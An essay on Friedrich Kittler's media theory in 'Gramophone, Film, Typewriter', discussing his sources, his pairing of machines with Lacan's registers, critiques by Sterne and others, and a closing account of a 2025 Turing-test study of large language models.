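# Friedrich Kittler's "Gramophone, Film, Typewriter": the claim that media determine our situation

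## The book, its sources and its opening sentence

*Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* is a work of media theory that the German literary scholar Friedrich Kittler (1943–2011) published in 1986. It deals with three machines of the late nineteenth century and what happened to writing after they arrived. Kittler argues that until about 1880, Europeans could store events in time only as letters or musical notes. He calls this the monopoly of writing. He calls the phonograph and the film camera, which came next, technical media because they record physical effects of sound and light without first turning them into signs. The typewriter, which spread in the same decades, mechanised writing. For Kittler, a medium is any technical system that stores, transmits or processes data. He drew a much larger claim from this history, that the media of a period determine what people can perceive, say and think,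 and what they take themselves to be. The preface opens with a short version of this claim: "Media determine our situation."

Kittler spent his childhood in Rochlitz, in Saxony, moved from East to West Germany with his family in 1958, and from 1963 studied German, Romance literature and philosophy at Freiburg. In *Kittler and the Media*, Geoffrey Winthrop-Young (2011), one of his English translators, divides his subsequent work into three stages. From the mid-1970s to the early 1980s Kittler wrote about literary texts, mostly German ones from the age of Goethe. For roughly the next two decades he wrote about media technologies, beginning with the phonograph, film and the typewriter and going on to digital machines. In his last years he turned to ancient Greece and its alphabet, which the Greeks also used to write down numbers and music. *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter*, published in 1986, falls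 near the start of the middle stage. Winthrop-Young warns against taking the scheme too seriously, and this book supports his warning, because in it Kittler writes about machines but still works like a literary scholar, quoting texts and commenting on them.

*Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* grew out of the second half of *Discourse Networks 1800/1900*, the thesis that qualified Kittler for a professorship and that Freiburg accepted only after eleven expert reports, as Heilmann and Schröter record in *Friedrich A. Kittler*. The thesis's German title, *Aufschreibesysteme* (roughly, "systems for writing down"), comes from the memoirs of Daniel Paul Schreber, a judge who described his own mental illness. Kittler (2016), in *Unpublished Preface to Discourse Networks*, explains that he used the word to ask where people put things on paper, in whose name and for whom. In the later book he asked the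 same sort of question about machines that can work without paper.

### How the book proceeds

The book has a preface, an introduction and three parts named after the machines in its title. The English translation came out in 1999, and a draft of its opening texts dates from 1997. Kittler (1997), in *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter*, calls the book "a story made up of such stories", meaning the ones people wrote down while the machines were still new. He reprints these stories, his favourites at length, with his own commentary in between. He draws on Rilke, Kafka and the philosopher Martin Heidegger, as well as on what Edison, Bell and the mathematician Alan Turing wrote about their own inventions and ideas. Most of the material dates from between 1880 and 1920, though Heidegger and Turing are later, and the preface's epigraph is from the American novelist Thomas Pynchon.

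Kittler looks to literature for the truth about machines for two reasons. The first is that the present has become hard to observe directly. The files that would explain it are classified, and data now pass between networked computers as unreadable series of numbers, so only stories are left. The second is that people who have grown up with recorded sound no longer notice anything strange in it. Writers who heard it for the first time did, and were frightened, and Kittler thinks their fright made them more exact witnesses than anyone living among many media can be. He calls what they wrote "a ghostly image of our present as future".

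One of Kittler's examples is Rilke's essay "Primal Sound". Rilke wondered what one would hear if one ran a phonograph needle along the coronal suture, the jagged seam across the top of a human skull. In *Rethinking the Materiality of Technical Media*, a published dialogue with van den Oever, Winthrop-Young grants that nobody will learn from this how a phonograph works. But Rilke grasped that a needle can play a groove whatever its origin. Even a seam in bone that no one ever wrote or spoke would produce a sound, and a theory of the phonograph has to start from that fact. *Friedrich Kittler's Media Scenes* reviews the book in the form of an instruction manual. Its first step, in the same spirit, is to describe a single situation, scene or image involving communications technology.

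The procedure has an obvious weakness because Kittler collects astonished writers. People who bought a gramophone, enjoyed it and thought no more about it left him nothing to quote. His texts are good evidence that the machines could shock, but they cannot show how many people were shocked or for how long.

### Four borrowed ideas

Kittler draws most heavily on the French historian of thought Michel Foucault, especially *The Order of Things* (1966). Foucault argued that each period has its own rules, mostly unnoticed, for what can count as a serious statement. Eighteenth-century naturalists sorted plants and animals by their visible parts. A few decades later, biologists had begun to ask which functions keep a body alive, and the old way of sorting no longer served their purpose. Nobody decided on the change, and on Foucault's account no single human subject persists through all the periods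 and unifies them.

Kittler kept all of this but objected that Foucault, who found his rules in libraries full of writing, forgot that writing is itself a communication medium with its own technology. Kittler thought this was why Foucault's studies stop just before other media reached the libraries. In Kittler's words, "Discourse analysis cannot be applied to sound archives or towers of film rolls." Fliethmann (2011), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on Kittler, accordingly describes his theory as an archaeology in Foucault's style without the restriction to print.

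To write about media other than print, Kittler needed terms that applied equally to a letter, a record and a radio signal. He took them from the mathematical theory of communication that the American engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948. In Shannon's model, a source selects a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, and the signal crosses a channel, where noise may corrupt it. A receiver then turns what arrives back into a message. The amount of information depends on which messages the source could have sent and how likely each was, not on what they mean. A choice among eight equally likely messages carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whether they are love letters or weather reports. When some messages are more likely than others, the average information per message is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each message.

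Heilmann and Schröter point out that, of all the stations in this model, Kittler cares most about the channel and how engineers built it at a given date. He also thought that Foucault had been doing something similar without the numbers. As Winthrop-Young and van den Oever explain it, a historian who looks for the rules of a discourse is also comparing what people said with what they could have said. The likeness is suggestive but loose, because Shannon's measure requires a definite set of possible messages with a probability for each, which no archive provides.

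Kittler took a division of mental life into three registers from the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. The symbolic is the order of signs, a finite set whose elements count only through their differences. For example, a cloakroom ticket numbered 41 identifies the right coat because 41 differs from 42, not because the number resembles the coat. The imaginary is the order of images in which a person sees a whole self. Lacan's model case is an infant of six to eighteen months who can barely control its limbs but is delighted to see its complete figure in the mirror. The real is what escapes both signs and images, and has little to do with "reality" in the everyday sense. A hiccup in the middle of a sentence is an example, because it happens to the body and belongs neither to the sentence nor to the speaker's picture of himself.

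According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jacques Lacan* (2013), by the 1970s Lacan pictured the three registers as rings interlocked so that breaking one frees the other two. Kittler instead separates the registers and assigns each its own machine. In the University of Chicago glossary entry *symbolic, real, imaginary*, Amanda Loos contrasts Kittler, who uses Lacan's scheme to distinguish kinds of media, with the film theorist Laura Mulvey, who had used it to explain what goes on inside a spectator.

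Kittler then reverses the relation. He writes that Lacan's distinction is the theory, "or merely an historical effect", of the separation between the machines. He therefore uses Lacan both as a tool of analysis and as one of the things analysed, which is bold and risky. Because Kittler describes the machines in Lacan's terms from the start, the neat fit between the two is unsurprising and cannot by itself show which came from the other.

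The last of the four thinkers Kittler draws on is the Canadian literary scholar Marshall McLuhan, who argued in *Understanding Media* (1964) that a medium matters more than anything it carries. Kittler fully accepts this, along with McLuhan's claim that the content of one medium is always another medium. Films and radio supply the content of television, and records and tapes supply the content of radio. A critic who discusses only the plot of a television film has therefore not yet discussed television.

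Kittler breaks with McLuhan over the subtitle of the same book, *The Extensions of Man*. If the wheel extends the foot and the telephone extends the ear, the human body came first and media were added to it. McLuhan knew that these additions also act on their users, and he described the driver as the servomechanism of his own car, a part that regulates the machine. But his account still starts with the human body. Winthrop-Young and van den Oever explain that, for Kittler, media and senses emerge together, and people learn what hearing or seeing is from the machines that do it. Kittler therefore writes "so-called Man" for the human being whom the humanities study, a figure he regards as a product of media rather than their author. He also disputes McLuhan's main title, *Understanding Media*. He says that understanding media is impossible because the dominant information technologies of the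 day control all understanding.

### "Media determine our situation"

Apparently, only description remains possible. The famous opening sentence begins by claiming that media determine our situation, then adds that the situation, "in spite or because of it", "deserves a description". Any description is also made with media, so it is part of the situation it describes and has to be attempted in spite of this. It is also attempted because media determine the situation, since nothing else about the situation would be as worth describing. Gill Partington's obituary in Radical Philosophy, *Friedrich Adolf Kittler, 1943–2011*, takes "description" as the name of Kittler's whole alternative to McLuhan, in which he sets out how technologies emerged and how their systems work, and leaves aside what they mean.

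The German wording, which Heilmann and Schröter quote, is "Medien bestimmen unsere Lage". *Bestimmen* is broader than "determine". It can mean to decide, to cause or to define, and botanists also use it for identifying a plant. *Lage* means situation or position, and in military German it is what officers assess before they give orders. Kittler takes up this military sense in his second sentence, which is about the situation conferences of the German General Staff, the grand ones around noon and the smaller ones in the evening, held over maps and sand tables. He then discusses Gottfried Benn, a poet and senior army doctor who demanded that literature too should recognise the situation. In 1941 Benn was working at the Army High Command in Berlin, with the files, the enemy positions and the deployment plans within reach. Kittler allows that someone in such a place might still have been able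 to recognise the situation.

The comparison shows that Kittler is after the kind of knowledge an officer at a map table needs, which is where things stand and what they can do, rather than what they express. It also shows how badly placed he thinks a writer of the 1980s is, with no map table and with the relevant data running between machines. The preface is not quite consistent about how bad this is. At one point Kittler writes that technologies that swallow up writing "render their own description impossible". By the end the situation "becomes recognizable" to anyone who can hear the circuits in the synthesised sound of a compact disc and who gives up the idea that man created media. Kittler never explains how to get from the first position to the second. He comes closest when he remarks that simple knowledge of the technology is enough, without philosophical inquiry into the essence of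 things.

Kittler acknowledges that stories of this kind "cannot replace a history of technology". However many one collects, they contain no numbers, while a blueprint or a circuit diagram can be turned only into another machine, not back into prose. He also promises to supply the technical and historical data behind the fictions, so the book contains two kinds of evidence, which support different claims. A frightened novelist's story can show what it was like to encounter the phonograph, but not what the phonograph caused.

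That difference matters because the opening claim has a weak and a strong reading, and Kittler's text feeds both.

On the weak reading, media set the conditions under which people can perceive, say or know anything. They limit what is possible but leave open what happens within those limits. This is close to Foucault's position with machines added, and Heilmann and Schröter summarise Kittler's basic idea in much these terms, saying that he studied the conditions that make statements possible and cared less about what any one text states. Kittler supports this reading in the preface when he says that what counts about media is their circuits, "the very schematism of perceptibility". (Schematism is Kant's word for the procedure by which the mind fits its concepts to what the senses deliver; Kittler moves the procedure into the hardware.) The introduction gives a modest example. Once machines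 could record the last singers of oral epic in Serbia and Croatia, scholars could study how epics were composed without writing in a way no earlier scholar could have. The recorder did not make anyone take up the subject, but Kittler claims that the subject would not have existed without such apparatus.

On the strong reading, media cause what happens, and human purposes do not drive it. The preface also supports this reading. Kittler writes there that real wars are not fought for people or fatherlands but take place between media, information technologies and data flows. Heilmann and Schröter find the same idea developed in his later lectures, where new media respond to existing media, as weapons respond to weapons, rather than to human needs or wants. But Kittler also writes in the preface that war produces most technological inventions, and Radical Philosophy's obituary accordingly names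 war as the engine of change in his histories. If so, war determines media and media determine our situation, which would make media only an intermediate cause. Kittler avoids this conclusion by treating the wars themselves as conflicts between media, so that the cause still lies in media.

The weak reading requires only examples of things that people could not perceive or say before a given machine existed. The strong reading requires a reason to think that events would have gone differently with other machines, and that money, law or policy do not explain them just as well. Kittler seldom makes clear which he means, and some of his best-known sentences fit either reading. "What remains of people is what media can store and communicate" is nearly a truism if it is about what later generations can know about the dead, but it is one of the most extreme claims in the book if it is about what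 a person is.

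## How sound, image and writing were separated

The history behind Kittler's opening sentence begins with the period he describes as the monopoly of writing. Europeans could then store events that unfold in time, such as speech, a storm or a man crossing a room, only as letters or musical notes. The alphabet has twenty-six letters and the scale has seven notes, and whatever these signs couldn't represent was lost. A written speech, for example, keeps the words without the speaker's cough or accent. Kittler also uses the example of Mount Sinai, where the Book of Exodus preserves the text of the law on the stone tablets but only the words for the thunder and trumpet that accompanied it. Pictures could preserve a face, though only at one moment. Historians worked within the same limit, studying peoples who wrote and calling everything else prehistory.

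In Kittler's account, readers imagined the sights and sounds that writing could not record. Perhaps as early as the age of Goethe, German schooling had taught people to write in one flowing hand and to read silently, until reading took so little effort that they stopped noticing the letters and saw and heard what the page described. The poet Novalis wrote that, if we read in the right way, the words unfold "a real, visible world" inside us. E. T. A. Hoffmann wanted to pass the picture in a writer's mind to the reader like an electric shock. Kittler concludes that the book became "both film and record around 1800", though only in readers' imaginations. He suggests that those who killed themselves after reading *The Sorrows of Young Werther* may really have seen its hero.

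This is the weakest step in the history. Novalis and Hoffmann were describing what they hoped reading would do, which is poor evidence of what most readers experienced. In his dialogue with van den Oever, Winthrop-Young raises a related doubt about *Discourse Networks*, Kittler's longer treatment of the period. The book describes a very bourgeois world, and he asks whether the habits of one class should stand for an epoch. Kittler also claims that recording removed the need to hallucinate while reading, yet people who own televisions still picture the characters in novels. His argument can still hold if he claims only that, before 1877, a lost voice could be heard again only in a reader's imagination.

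### Machines that stored time

In July 1877 Edison shouted "Hullo!" into a telephone mouthpiece with a point attached to its diaphragm. The point marked a moving strip of paraffin paper, and when he ran the strip through again, a faint "Hullo!" came out. By December he had a machine with a tinfoil-covered cylinder that played back "Mary Had a Little Lamb". In his chapter on the gramophone, Kittler stresses that this machine does not separate speech from noise. A person listening in a crowded room picks out words and ignores the scraping chairs, but the needle moves with whatever moves the diaphragm. The Parisian poet Charles Cros had described much the same device in a sealed letter to the Academy of Sciences eight months before Edison's machine worked. Cros's technical description mentioned noises, but his later poem about the invention has only beloved voices and musical dreams. The poem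 leaves out the recording of noise, which for Kittler was what made the phonograph new.

The phonograph grew out of a change in how people described sound. European music theory described it by intervals, which are ratios between whole numbers. Half a string sounds an octave higher than the whole string, and two thirds of it sounds a fifth higher. Nineteenth-century physicists measured frequency, the number of vibrations per second. A string vibrating 100 times a second also produces overtones at 200, 300, 400 and so on, and the one at 700 matches no note of a European scale that starts from the string's own pitch. Frequencies can describe a scream or a slammed door as well as a chord, but the scream and the slam can't be written on a staff. Edison's phonograph recorded vibrations, so it could capture all of these sounds.

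Kittler's best illustration is a method that the musicologist Erich von Hornbostel suggested for transcribing music that sounded chaotic to Europeans. The researcher records a performance at normal speed and plays it back more slowly. At half speed the music sounds an octave lower, and single measures, even single notes, become distinct enough to write down. Hornbostel still wanted a score, but his score was a selection from a stored recording. He could return to the recording for whatever the score left out, while earlier transcribers could only ask for another performance.

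Kittler draws on the film theorist Rudolf Arnheim to explain what a recording has that a score lacks. A painted portrait's resemblance to the sitter depends on the painter's skill and honesty, while a photograph resembles the sitter because light from that face altered the plate. Arnheim wrote that since photography, we expect reproductions to "guarantee this resemblance" by being products of the thing they show. A sound recording meets the same condition because the sound waves cut their own shape into the groove.

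Arnheim's argument shows that a recording is caused by what it records, but not that it is accurate. Jonathan Sterne (2003), in *The Audible Past*, a history of sound reproduction, describes the early phonograph of the American ethnologist Jesse Walter Fewkes, which ran on a foot treadle. Fewkes pedalled faster when the singing interested him, which changed the pitch. Speeds varied so much on early field recordings that listeners sometimes cannot tell whether a note was an A or a C, even though the singer's voice cut the groove. Winthrop-Young and van den Oever also discuss a later limit on Arnheim's point, since a computer can now produce a lifelike picture of a tree that never existed.

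Photography had met Arnheim's condition for decades before Edison, but Kittler thinks the phonograph and film changed more because they store the flow of time, whereas a photograph stops it. Edison showed his kinetoscope, a peephole viewer for moving pictures, in the early 1890s, and in 1895 the Lumière brothers in France and the Skladanowsky brothers in Germany added projection.

The typewriter mechanised writing but did not store sights or sounds. Rasmus Malling-Hansen in Copenhagen and Christopher Latham Sholes in Milwaukee developed machines fit for mass production in the 1860s. Edison declined a joint venture with Sholes, and the arms manufacturer Remington took up Sholes's machine. Handwriting shows traces of the individual writer, but a typewriter key makes the same mark whoever presses it. Gutenberg had standardised printed letters four centuries earlier, but printers still worked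 from authors' handwritten pages, whereas the typewriter standardised letters as they were written.

Kittler thinks this left literature with a narrower job. Once other machines supplied voices and moving images, writers had only letters to work with, and he credits the poet Stéphane Mallarmé with seeing at once that literature consists of twenty-six of them. (Mallarmé's own figure was twenty-four, as Alloa, in *Au pied de la lettre. L'infrastructuralisme de Kittler*, points out, because he followed an old spelling without j and v.)

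Nietzsche is Kittler's most famous case of a typewriter changing what someone wrote. Nearly blind, he bought one of Malling-Hansen's machines in 1882, and when a friend remarked that his style had become more like a telegram, he replied that our writing tools take part in our thoughts. As Alloa recounts, Nietzsche went back to the pen after a few weeks, but Kittler sees the experiment as the point when he finally moved from arguments to aphorisms. This reading fits the dates poorly, because Nietzsche had already published a book of aphorisms, *Human, All Too Human*, in 1878, before he owned a typewriter. His bad eyesight, which made him want the machine, is also an obvious reason for writing briefly.

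Kittler's dating is a more general problem. He speaks of a break around 1880 and says the three machines arrived at the same time, but about thirty years separate the first of these typewriters from projected film. That is quick compared with the centuries in which writing had no rival, though too slow for a single event.

### One machine for each register

Kittler next pairs each machine with one of Lacan's three registers. He pairs the typewriter with the symbolic because typing has the features Lacan attributes to signs in general. The typist selects characters from the keyboard's finite stock, and spaces separate the letters, whereas handwriting runs in a continuous line.

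Kittler assigns film to Lacan's imaginary. The camera cuts the body into still frames, but a cinema audience sees it move smoothly. Like Lacan's infant at the mirror, the audience sees a whole body where there are only pieces. Kittler adds that film was the first medium to store the moving doubles that people take for their own bodies, and that Lacan used film to record infants' delight at their reflections.

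Kittler assigns the real to the phonograph because it records all the noise a larynx makes before anyone sorts it into language. He connects this with Freud's consulting room, where patients were free to babble. A stammer or a sigh could matter as much there as a well-made sentence, and a phonograph would have recorded them all alike.

The typewriter's pairing with Lacan's order of signs is the easiest of these pairings to follow and the least specific to its machine. A printer's case of type is also a finite stock of separate letters, and Kittler says that Lacan used an old-fashioned letter-box as his illustration. The typewriter changed how people write by letting authors compose directly in such letters, but it did not create the order that Lacan describes.

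Film is a harder case, since a strip of separate frames looks more like a row of typed letters than a flowing image. Kittler knew this and built his film chapter on it. *When something ceases not to write itself*, an essay on Kittler and Lacan, quotes his formula for the history of cinema: "Chopping or cutting in the real, fusion or flow in the imaginary". Boillat (2004), in *Friedrich Kittler, Grammophon, Film, Typewriter*, a review for a French film history journal, similarly explains that the cuts are in the filmstrip, while the continuity is in what the spectator sees.

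This answers the objection but weakens the scheme, because Kittler has now classed film by its effect on an audience and the phonograph by what is in its groove. Film belongs at least partly to the real if we class it by what is on the strip, since the objects in front of the camera produced every frame. If we class the phonograph by what people hear, much of it moves to the imaginary. Sterne reports the story of an Australian woman who bought a phonograph to hear her son, killed in the war in South Africa, playing the clarinet. She was surely listening to him rather than to noise that comes before meaning. The three pairings therefore work better as descriptions of something each machine can do than as a division of the human mind among three machines.

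Winthrop-Young calls the film part the weakest in the book and says that Kittler thought so too. In his dialogue with van den Oever, he describes Kittler's later lectures, *Optical Media*, as almost an act of atonement for it. He suspects that Kittler disliked the imaginary as a register and wanted to get past it to the real and the symbolic. Boillat finds that the book adds little to film history. It discusses only one film in detail, *The Cabinet of Dr. Caligari*, and treats cinema as the silent projection of images, though its own chapter on the phonograph should have led to sound film. That omission matters to the argument because sound film combines two of the supposedly separate streams. Kittler replies briefly in his introduction that electric media's later ability to recombine the streams does not undo their separation. Sound film gives him some support, since engineers had to synchronise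 sound and picture because they had recorded them separately.

### Can a product of the machines explain them?

Kittler goes further than these pairings and suggests that Lacan's distinction is itself an effect of the machines. Structuralist theory, he says, only spells out what information channels have been carrying since about 1900. His evidence comes mostly from Lacan's practice. Lacan filmed infants and called "the world of the symbolic the world of the machine". He also read Poe's story "The Purloined Letter" in a way that, for Kittler, turns it into a Markov chain, a sequence in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it.

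A theory can owe its existence to the things it explains without contradiction. Telescopes led astronomers to theories about the moons of Jupiter, and some of those theories are correct. But Kittler runs into difficulty because he also applies Lacan's terms to the centuries before the phonograph. He says that texts and scores stored a symbolic kind of time, while whatever happened in the real went unrecorded. If that is true of Goethe's Germany, the distinction held before the machines existed, and they can at most have helped someone notice it. Kittler cannot use the distinction for 1800 if the machines really produced it. The first option is more sensible and preserves most of his history, but it means giving up the idea that Lacan's theory is merely an effect of the machines.

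The evidence for any influence is also thin. Lacan did think about machines, but the Markov chains suggest the influence of cybernetics and computing, not of an office typewriter of the 1860s. Boillat similarly complains that the book as a whole sometimes gives too little support for the links Kittler draws between machines and models of the mind. Establishing an influence on Lacan would require tracing what he read, watched and used. *Successful Paranoia* (2019), an essay on Kittler as a historian of science, says that Kittler did not do this kind of research but relied on existing histories, in which he looked for symbolic structures. The essay blames this habit on his reading of Lacan and concludes that he ended up reinforcing a philosophical idealism, a result at odds with his aim of replacing spirit with hardware.

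### Sterne's case for social practice

Sterne argues that social practice shaped recorded sound from the start, including the mechanisms of the machines. His first example is the ear phonautograph, which Alexander Graham Bell and the physician Clarence Blake made with a dead person's middle ear. Speech vibrated the eardrum, and the device traced the vibrations. Bell hoped that deaf pupils would practise a sound until their tracing matched that of a hearing speaker. The plan failed, but Sterne argues that the eardrum was the model for the diaphragms in every later sound machine. Before anyone could build such a machine, researchers had to start treating hearing as a mechanical function and speech as one kind of vibration among others.

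Sterne then shows how much work went into giving the machines something to record. One successful Victor record of a London street came from a civic group that wanted Parliament to hear the traffic. It took more than twenty attempts, because a policeman standing near the gramophone kept making remarks into the horn. Frances Densmore, who recorded Native American songs, told singers to hold a steady tone and leave out their customary yells, since she wanted only the melody. In his view, people produced the "original" for the machine rather than using the machine to copy one that already existed.

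Sterne also disputes the permanence of early recordings. Kittler follows his account of Edison's first success with a line from *Scientific American*'s 1877 response to the invention, "Speech has become, as it were, immortal." Sterne calls such promises fiction, because a tinfoil recording was practically destroyed once it left the machine. Wax cylinders also wore out. More durable records and the archives to keep them came later, partly because people wanted them so much.

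Even then, scholars often trusted paper more than recordings. The folklorist John Lomax made over 250 recordings for *Cowboy Songs* (1910), but only 47 had reached the Library of Congress by 1958. The rest were lost or broken. Folklorists and anthropologists of the time worked mainly from transcriptions. Even if writing lost its monopoly on storage around 1880, it kept its authority in these disciplines for much longer.

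Kittler's defenders have a good answer to the first example, because Kittler tells a similar story. His gramophone chapter describes how Robert Willis produced vowel-like sounds with a cogwheel in 1829, Wilhelm Weber had a tuning fork scratch its vibrations into sooty glass in 1830, and Édouard-Léon Scott patented a machine for writing sound in 1857. Kittler also quotes a novel by Villiers de l'Isle-Adam in which Edison is surprised that no great inventor of earlier centuries thought of the phonograph, since its parts are so simple that Abraham could have built one. Kittler agrees about the parts but says the idea was missing, because people first had to think of the soul as a nervous system. He and Sterne therefore agree that a new science of sound and hearing had to come before the machine, but Sterne examines in much more detail the people who did that science and what they wanted from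 it.

The studio evidence also supports Kittler in one respect, since the machines recorded sounds that a writer could have left out. Densmore had to ask for the yells to stop because the phonograph would have recorded them, and the policeman spoiled the takes because the gramophone picked him up along with the traffic. Someone writing down the song or describing the street could have omitted both. Sterne himself accepts that the original sound has a causal relation to its reproduction. As for permanence, Edison's "Hullo!" had to last only until he replayed it to prove that a machine could store time, although Hornbostel's comparisons needed recordings that lasted.

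Part of the dispute is about what "medium" means. For Sterne, a machine is only a technology until people, institutions and habits form around it and make it a medium. He points out that people once used the telephone for broadcasting and radio for messages between two points, so the technology alone did not determine its use. Kittler's definition covers only the technical system. With it he can say precisely what a phonograph can store, but he cannot explain why Densmore wanted melodies without yells or why so many of Lomax's cylinders disappeared.

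A listener cannot always tell what is on a phonograph cylinder. Technicians once catalogued an old recording as a man singing with a drum. The archivists Anthony Seeger and Louise Spear examined it closely and found that the "drum" was the sound of the needle hitting a crack.

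## The computer, the single digital channel and the end of so-called Man

In Kittler's history, sound, image and writing stayed separate for about a century, until the computer brought them back together by storing all of them as numbers. He traces the computer to the typewriter, which, unlike the gramophone and film, recorded neither sights nor sounds.

### From the typewriter to the universal machine

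Kittler links the typewriter to the computer through Alan Turing. Turing's handwriting at school was so bad that he lost marks in mathematics, and he planned an "exceedingly crude" typewriter, though nothing came of it. In 1936 he described an even cruder abstract machine, which Kittler sees as a typewriter reduced to its principle, without the page, most of the keys or the typist.

The machine works on a paper strip of squares, each either blank or marked. It scans one square, writes or erases a sign or leaves the square alone, moves one square left or right, and repeats. A table of rules determines what it does. If the strip holds three strokes in a row and the machine starts on the first, two rules are enough to add one more. When the machine scans a stroke, it leaves it and moves right, and when it scans a blank, it writes a stroke and stops. It therefore passes over the three strokes,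 writes a fourth in the next square and halts.

Adding two strokes is harder, because the machine has to continue after the first blank and stop after the second, although both squares look the same. Turing therefore gave his machines internal states, so that the next step depends on both the state and the sign. Kittler's step-by-step description leaves out the states.

A table of rules is finite, so it can be written on the strip as a string of signs. Turing showed how to design one machine, the universal machine, that looks up the rules on its strip and applies them to the data further along. It can do the work of any machine whose table is on the strip, such as the one that adds strokes.

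Kittler also claims that "all conceivable data processing machines" are merely states of this one, and that Turing proved it mathematically. Turing proved something narrower, that one machine of his type can imitate every other machine of his type. The wider claim, that a Turing machine can compute whatever anyone could compute by following definite rules, is the Church–Turing thesis. It isn't a theorem, because "following definite rules" is an informal idea and a proof would need a formal one. The evidence for it is still strong, since very different attempts to make the idea precise have all defined the same set of computable functions. Kittler's history can rest on the thesis, so the correction makes it only slightly less certain.

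The case for the typewriter as an ancestor of the computer is weaker. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) explained digital computers to philosophers by comparing them to a human computer, a clerk who calculates on paper and must follow a book of rules. When estimating how much the clerk's paper could store, he remarked that "Variations in handwriting are ignored." Kittler says the typewriter likewise removed such variations from writing, and he is right that the two machines are similar, since both work with a small set of separate signs. But Turing could have taken such signs from arithmetic, and his abandoned schoolboy plan for a typewriter is weak evidence that he took them from typewriters.

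### One channel for everything

The introduction to *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* opens by forecasting that optical fibre will reach every household and carry television, radio, telephone calls and mail as numbers in a single format. Kittler argues that the Pentagon wanted fibre between its radar stations, missile bases and army staffs because copper cables would conduct the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion into every computer attached to them, while glass would not. (The electronics at each end of a fibre still need shielding.) The public would get its entertainment as a by-product. Once everything is a number, any medium can turn into any other, and the digital link will "erase the very concept of medium".

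Kittler's argument requires digitized sound as well as the universal machine. The machine can imitate machines that jump between separate states, but a sound wave is continuous, so engineers first have to measure it at intervals and round off each measurement. A compact disc uses 44,100 measurements a second for each channel, with 16 bits per measurement. A three-second spoken sentence in mono therefore takes 44,100 × 16 × 3 = 2,116,800 bits. Typed out, the same sentence might have 40 characters. If each is one of 27 equally likely signs (26 letters and a space), it carries log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits, so the whole sentence carries about 190 bits.

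The recording is about 11,000 times larger. Compression would shrink both figures, since some letters are more common than others and neighbouring sound measurements tend to be close in value, but the recording would still be much larger. Much of the difference is what the monopoly of writing had left out, such as the speaker's pitch, accent and breath. The figures also show why Kittler began with a cable. A modem of the mid-1980s running at 1,200 bits a second would have taken about a sixth of a second to send the typed sentence and nearly half an hour to send the recording.

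Kittler predicted the change in channels and formats very well. In 1986 telephone calls, films and letters mostly reached people by different routes, as he stressed, and now they can all arrive as bits through one fibre.

It is less clear whether distinct media have disappeared. De Brabandere (2025), writing on photography and AI, takes up the media theorist Joanna Zylinska's suggestion that photography survives as a "resemblance concept". On this view, an image belongs with photographs if it looks and feels like one to a human observer, however a computer produced it. Kittler would call that resemblance a surface effect, and he allowed that such effects would last "for an interim period". Forty years later, people still distinguish films from phone calls, but Kittler's forecast is hard to refute because he never said how long the interim would last.

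Digital sound and images also differ below the surface, because the differences between hearing and sight shape how each is encoded as bits. An MP3 encoder discards sounds that a listener probably wouldn't notice, and a JPEG encoder discards visual detail that a viewer probably wouldn't notice. Kittler came close to this point when he wrote that a compromise between engineers and salespeople decides how poor the sound from a television may be. His own definition of a medium is also broad enough to cover a computer network, so his forecast makes better sense as one medium absorbing several than as the end of media.

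Digitisation also removes Arnheim's guarantee that a recording resembles its source. Winthrop-Young and van den Oever discuss this problem for pictures, but it also applies to the three-second sentence. Its two million bits may come from a microphone, or a program may have calculated them, and a listener may not be able to tell which from the numbers alone. To know whether anyone spoke, the listener has to ask where the file came from, as a historian does with a letter. So if the phonograph ever gave access to Lacan's real, a digital recording does so only for someone who already trusts its source.

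### So-called Man and the Turing test

Kittler argues that machines also took apart the human being whom philosophers and literary scholars thought they were studying. Steam engines had replaced muscles without changing this idea of the human being much, since nobody had defined humanity by its muscles. Around 1880, he argues, machines began to take over functions of the central nervous system. Researchers had to study eyes, ears and brains as mechanisms to build these machines, and engineers had to treat letters as forms with differences and frequencies, rather than as the expression of a person, to make writing faster. Hegel had called the whole of literate inner life Spirit. Kittler finds only two fields in its place, and writes that "So-called Man is split up into physiology and information technology."

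The history is not enough to support that conclusion. A phonograph stores a voice but doesn't recognise it, and being able to study hearing and codes in separate laboratories doesn't show that a person is merely the two added together. Kittler has a better case when a machine takes over a whole conversation, and for that he turns to the test Turing proposed in 1950.

In Kittler's version, a computer and a human each exchange typed messages with a judge, whom he calls a censor, and the judge must decide which is which. Whenever the machine gives itself away, it improves its program by learning, so the game never ends. Kittler writes that in this game so-called Man "coincides with his simulation". He adds that this is already true before anyone plays, because the judge receives typescript rather than handwriting.

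Turing's own game begins with three people. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another asks them questions to find out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. Later in the paper he has the machine play against a man. He wants the answers typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that the players' voices don't give them away. Turing says he wanted to draw "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man", and not to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions.

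Kittler leaves the man and the woman out of Turing's imitation game and turns a question about how often the interrogator errs into a claim about identity. Turing predicted only that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. He also thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and Kittler agrees. Nietzsche had asked in 1874 whether people were perhaps just thinking, writing and speaking machines, and Kittler credits Turing with showing that this was not a real question.

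When Kittler wrote, no machine came close to succeeding at this game. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported that one had succeeded. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from an online research platform. In each round, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time, and after five minutes chose the one they thought was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games. The main programs were two large language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, which learn to produce text from the statistics of a large amount of existing writing. The study also used ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

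The interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With the same instructions, the figure for LLaMa was 56 per cent. With only minimal instructions to pass as human, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent and LLaMa to 38. ELIZA scored 23 per cent, slightly better than GPT-4o, an older language model that also had no persona. Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 met Turing's modest standard, since the interrogators were right only 64 per cent of the time.

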